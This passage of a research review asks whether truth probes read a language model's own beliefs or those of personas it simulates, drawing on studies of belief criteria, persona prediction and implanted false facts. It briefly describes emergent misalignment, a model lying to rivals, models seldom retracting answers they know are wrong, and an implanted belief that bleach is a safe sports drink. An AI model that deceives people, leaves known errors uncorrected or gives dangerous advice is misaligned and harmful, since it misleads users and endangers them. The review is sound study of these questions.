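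True statements cancel out in the network's activations, leaving a remainder only when a statement is false. The network then rescales its activations to a fixed length, a standard step in language models that is unrelated to the normalisation in CCS. After a true statement, the prediction for the next attribute makes up more of the total, so the prediction becomes more confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this network a linear probe can separate true from false statements after the rescaling but not without it.

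They found signs of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B. The correct ending of a sentence was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model towards the average true statement tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Annotators marked 2.1% of the events in 2,913 news articles as certainly false, and two events from the same article both had this mark about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels normally record whether an event is reported as having happened, not whether the report is true. The resignation in an accurate sentence such as "The minister did not resign" would be marked false, so the clustering may only show that denials appear together.

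### A true statement or a truthful text

In both accounts, truth is worth tracking because it gives information about the source. A mistake in an otherwise reliable encyclopaedia would distinguish a probe for the truth of statements from a probe for the kind of text. The first should score the mistake as false, while the second should still give it a fairly high score. The four-token texts contain no such cases, since their two statements are always both true or both random, so training on them gives a network no reason to represent truth and kind of text separately.

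Joshi's reliable sources could be recognisable by style alone, whereas Ravfogel's network has to retrieve a stored fact and compare it with the text. That stored fact is a better candidate for the model's own belief than the truth direction, which only represents whether the text matches the fact. But "true" in this network means matching the attribute the training text gives most often, which is close to the common-belief reading.

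Neither account, as tested, explains why readings reversed in the chakra conversation. The errors in the training texts are random, so a network that classifies a text as unreliable should assign low confidence to every answer, without favouring one particular false answer. Real errors are often shared, as with people who believe both that the moon landing was a hoax and that the Earth is flat. An obvious next experiment would give every subject one popular wrong attribute that all the unreliable texts repeat. If half the texts were unreliable, the reliable and unreliable texts would be symmetrical again, and the network could learn to distinguish them without representing either group as right.

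### Four criteria for a belief

Knowing where a representation came from does not settle whether to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, who had earlier criticised the first truth probes, set out four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Score settled facts that the training text covered well |
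| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | Compare "The cup is to the right of the dog" with "The dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | Train a probe on cities and apply it to numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Change the representation and see whether the output changes as a change of belief would predict |

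All four are matters of degree, and their justification is partly practical. A model might track truth differently for every topic, but such scattered representations would be hard to put to use. Accuracy is also partly a practical choice, because reasonableness is much harder to test, even though a model trained on falsehoods could have reasonable beliefs that are nearly all wrong.

The use criterion is the hardest to check, because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and goals. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false inside the model, its advice should change from the umbrella to the newspaper. This test is more demanding than Marks and Tegmark's steering test, which required only a label to change.

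Mendozza and Søgaard applied the four criteria to large models in 2026, probing both whole layers and single attention heads. Accuracy was high, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate across models. Training probes on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but this is partly because such training favours directions that work for all the subjects included.

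Moderate coherence has two possible causes. The model's assessments may conflict with each other, as people's do, or the probe may be mixing truth with something else, such as wording. A better probe would help only in the second case.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism, which roughly says that a state is a belief if it functions as one. By that standard, it matters a good deal whether the state functions as a belief of the model itself or of a speaker the model is simulating.

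### Would a character's belief pass?

Darwin's beliefs would meet these criteria quite well. He was right about most everyday facts, so a probe for what Darwin thinks would be accurate on the simple sentences that researchers use. His views were fairly coherent and covered many subjects, and a single method might work for reading them all. When a model speaks as Darwin, its answers should also depend more directly on what he believed than on modern physics.

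Only accuracy could exclude him, and only if the test included facts he would have rejected, such as continental drift. Accuracy would not exclude a modern expert or the well-informed assistant that a chatbot normally plays.

The experiments with false-belief stories suggest that models represent characters' beliefs in a way that would meet at least part of the standard. Steele and colleagues found that answers about belief and about reality share a slot. If so, changing the slot's contents would show that the model uses them, but not whose belief had changed.

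A state can also affect what a model does while conflicting with knowledge the model shows elsewhere. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) collected wrong answers that models could recognise as wrong when asked a separate question. The models seldom retracted these answers. A truth probe's reading at the moment of answering often differed from the knowledge they showed elsewhere, yet steering the internal state that the probe measured changed whether they retracted. That state looks more like a momentary commitment to an answer than a lasting belief.

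Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time. They suggest that within a conversation, new information should perhaps not generally make a model drop some of its beliefs. For separating a model from its characters, stability across speakers matters more, and their remark that true beliefs help liars as well as honest speakers suggests a way to test it. If a model tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite, one change to its belief should have opposite effects:

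| | Told to an ally | Told to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the secret bit as 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Researchers change the representation to 0 | 0 | 1 |

A direction for the prescribed answer would instead push both replies the same way. Jayabahu's steering experiment came close to this test, but the steering hardly changed the answers to rivals, so it provides no evidence that the model used the direction as a belief.

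### Role-play, a usual persona or shared knowledge

Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot is role-play "all the way down", so they would not expect to find a belief behind the roles. They compare it to a player of twenty questions who never chooses an object. When asked to think of an object, a model only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits those answers equally well. Similarly, a model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text continues.

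The analogy works well for personality but less well for plain facts. Nothing fixes the secret object until the model names it. But training has already fixed what a model associates with the capital of France, so regenerating the reply will nearly always give Paris. Shanahan and colleagues could answer that this consistency belongs to the knowledgeable assistant the model is playing. They take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters, so a successful probe would not refute them, though they would dispute calling what it found a belief.

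Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument from Shanahan's earlier work, that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They argue that a system's training goal does not determine how the system reaches it. For example, evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people track the truth in many areas because it helped them do so.

Marks and colleagues accept that characters have beliefs but are more cautious about whether the model itself does. They compare the model to an author. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda is applying for, the model must represent what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues think later training teaches the model, as author, what kind of person the Assistant is.

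They support this with cases in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior more broadly. Training a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but not if the user's messages in the training data ask for such code, since writing it is then no evidence that the Assistant is bad. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can make it say that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the 19th century might have. They also cite evidence that models use the same internal features for the Assistant as for people and fictional characters.

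The bird example is a problem for reading the model's own belief from its answers, because a change of style changed a factual claim. But Marks and colleagues' explanation also attributes an estimate to the model itself. They write that such training raises "the LLM's credence" that the Assistant is living in the 19th century. The Assistant presumably has no doubts about the date, so the estimate isn't the Assistant's. If models have any beliefs of their own, estimates of who is speaking are good candidates, though a truth probe trained on statements about cities would not find them.

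Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views of what might lie behind the characters a model simulates. The first is the masked shoggoth, an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and would presumably have its own view of the facts. The second is that the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the second view, it would be a mistake to look for the model's belief behind the Assistant's.

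A model may have one store of facts that all its simulated speakers draw on, just as an author has to know where the Eiffel Tower is to write convincingly about a character who is wrong about it. Ravfogel's network works this way on a small scale. After a false statement, it became less confident, but it kept the memorised facts and still gave them some extra weight. Probes could also read the correct answer in models that had learned to answer wrongly for Bob.

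For plain facts, this shared knowledge is probably the most defensible meaning of "own belief". It is much less clear that this meaning extends to disputed questions. Herrmann and Levinstein mention free will and the benefits of multivitamins as topics on which people would like to know what a model thinks. Sources disagree about these, so the shared knowledge may include only who holds which view, and the model may reach a verdict only when it simulates a particular character answering.

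### Believing and playing a believer

A model playing someone who holds a belief can also behave just like a model that holds it. Researchers who implant false facts commonly use four tests: multiple-choice questions that include the correct answer, multiple-choice questions that omit it, open questions on the topic, and a task where the model reasons about which of two versions is true. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four for the claim that honey spoils quickly, after a system prompt that only told it to pretend the claim was true. It scored about as high when the prompt also supplied the real fact or warned that its training had included something false.

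The tests may still work in ordinary use, because nobody tells the model to pretend. The problem is more serious for methods that implant beliefs, because training a model on documents that assert a falsehood could teach it to pretend to believe the falsehood without being told to. Tests of belief depth make this pretence harder to keep up, but a model that pretended consistently enough would still pass them.

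One proposed test uses beliefs so harmful that a model might refuse to act them out. Suppose researchers implant in a model the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, and a user about to drink undiluted bleach asks whether that is safe. A model that believes the claim should say yes, but one that is only pretending might break character to prevent harm.

In a first trial on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction to pretend scored highest, at only 20%, and the model trained on 10,000 documents about bleach did worse. That model had also done poorly on the open questions, so it may never have learned the claim. Neither refusal nor compliance clearly shows what a model believes. Safety training could make a model that believed the claim refuse every question about drinking bleach, and some models produce harmful text in settings they recognise as fictional. A fairer test would implant a harmless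 claim that becomes dangerous only when combined with another fact. For example, a model that believed uranium was lighter than air should think it safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests cases where the persona's beliefs differ from what is true. The researchers trained the model on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a claim even though the claim is false. A model that only predicted what Qwen3 would say should act as if the claim were true, whereas one that relied on its own assessment should not. The model adopted harmless claims to a moderate degree and harmful ones much less. When the same information appeared only in the prompt, the model did not adopt the claims at all.

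The moderate adoption suggests that the model is partly predicting a persona. A character who sincerely believed that bleach was safe would see no harm in recommending it, so the drop for harmful claims apparently means that something in the model still represented the danger, which requires the real facts. But the drop could also come from safety training that makes the model react to certain topics, and the uranium design would help distinguish these explanations too.

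Truth probes could help show whether a model has beliefs apart from the speakers it simulates, if researchers first tested the probes on pretence. They would tell a model to pretend that a false claim is true, keep only the probes that still score the claim as false, and then apply those probes to models with implanted beliefs. The opposite-day training was a version of the first step, but the resulting probe still failed after the chakra conversation.
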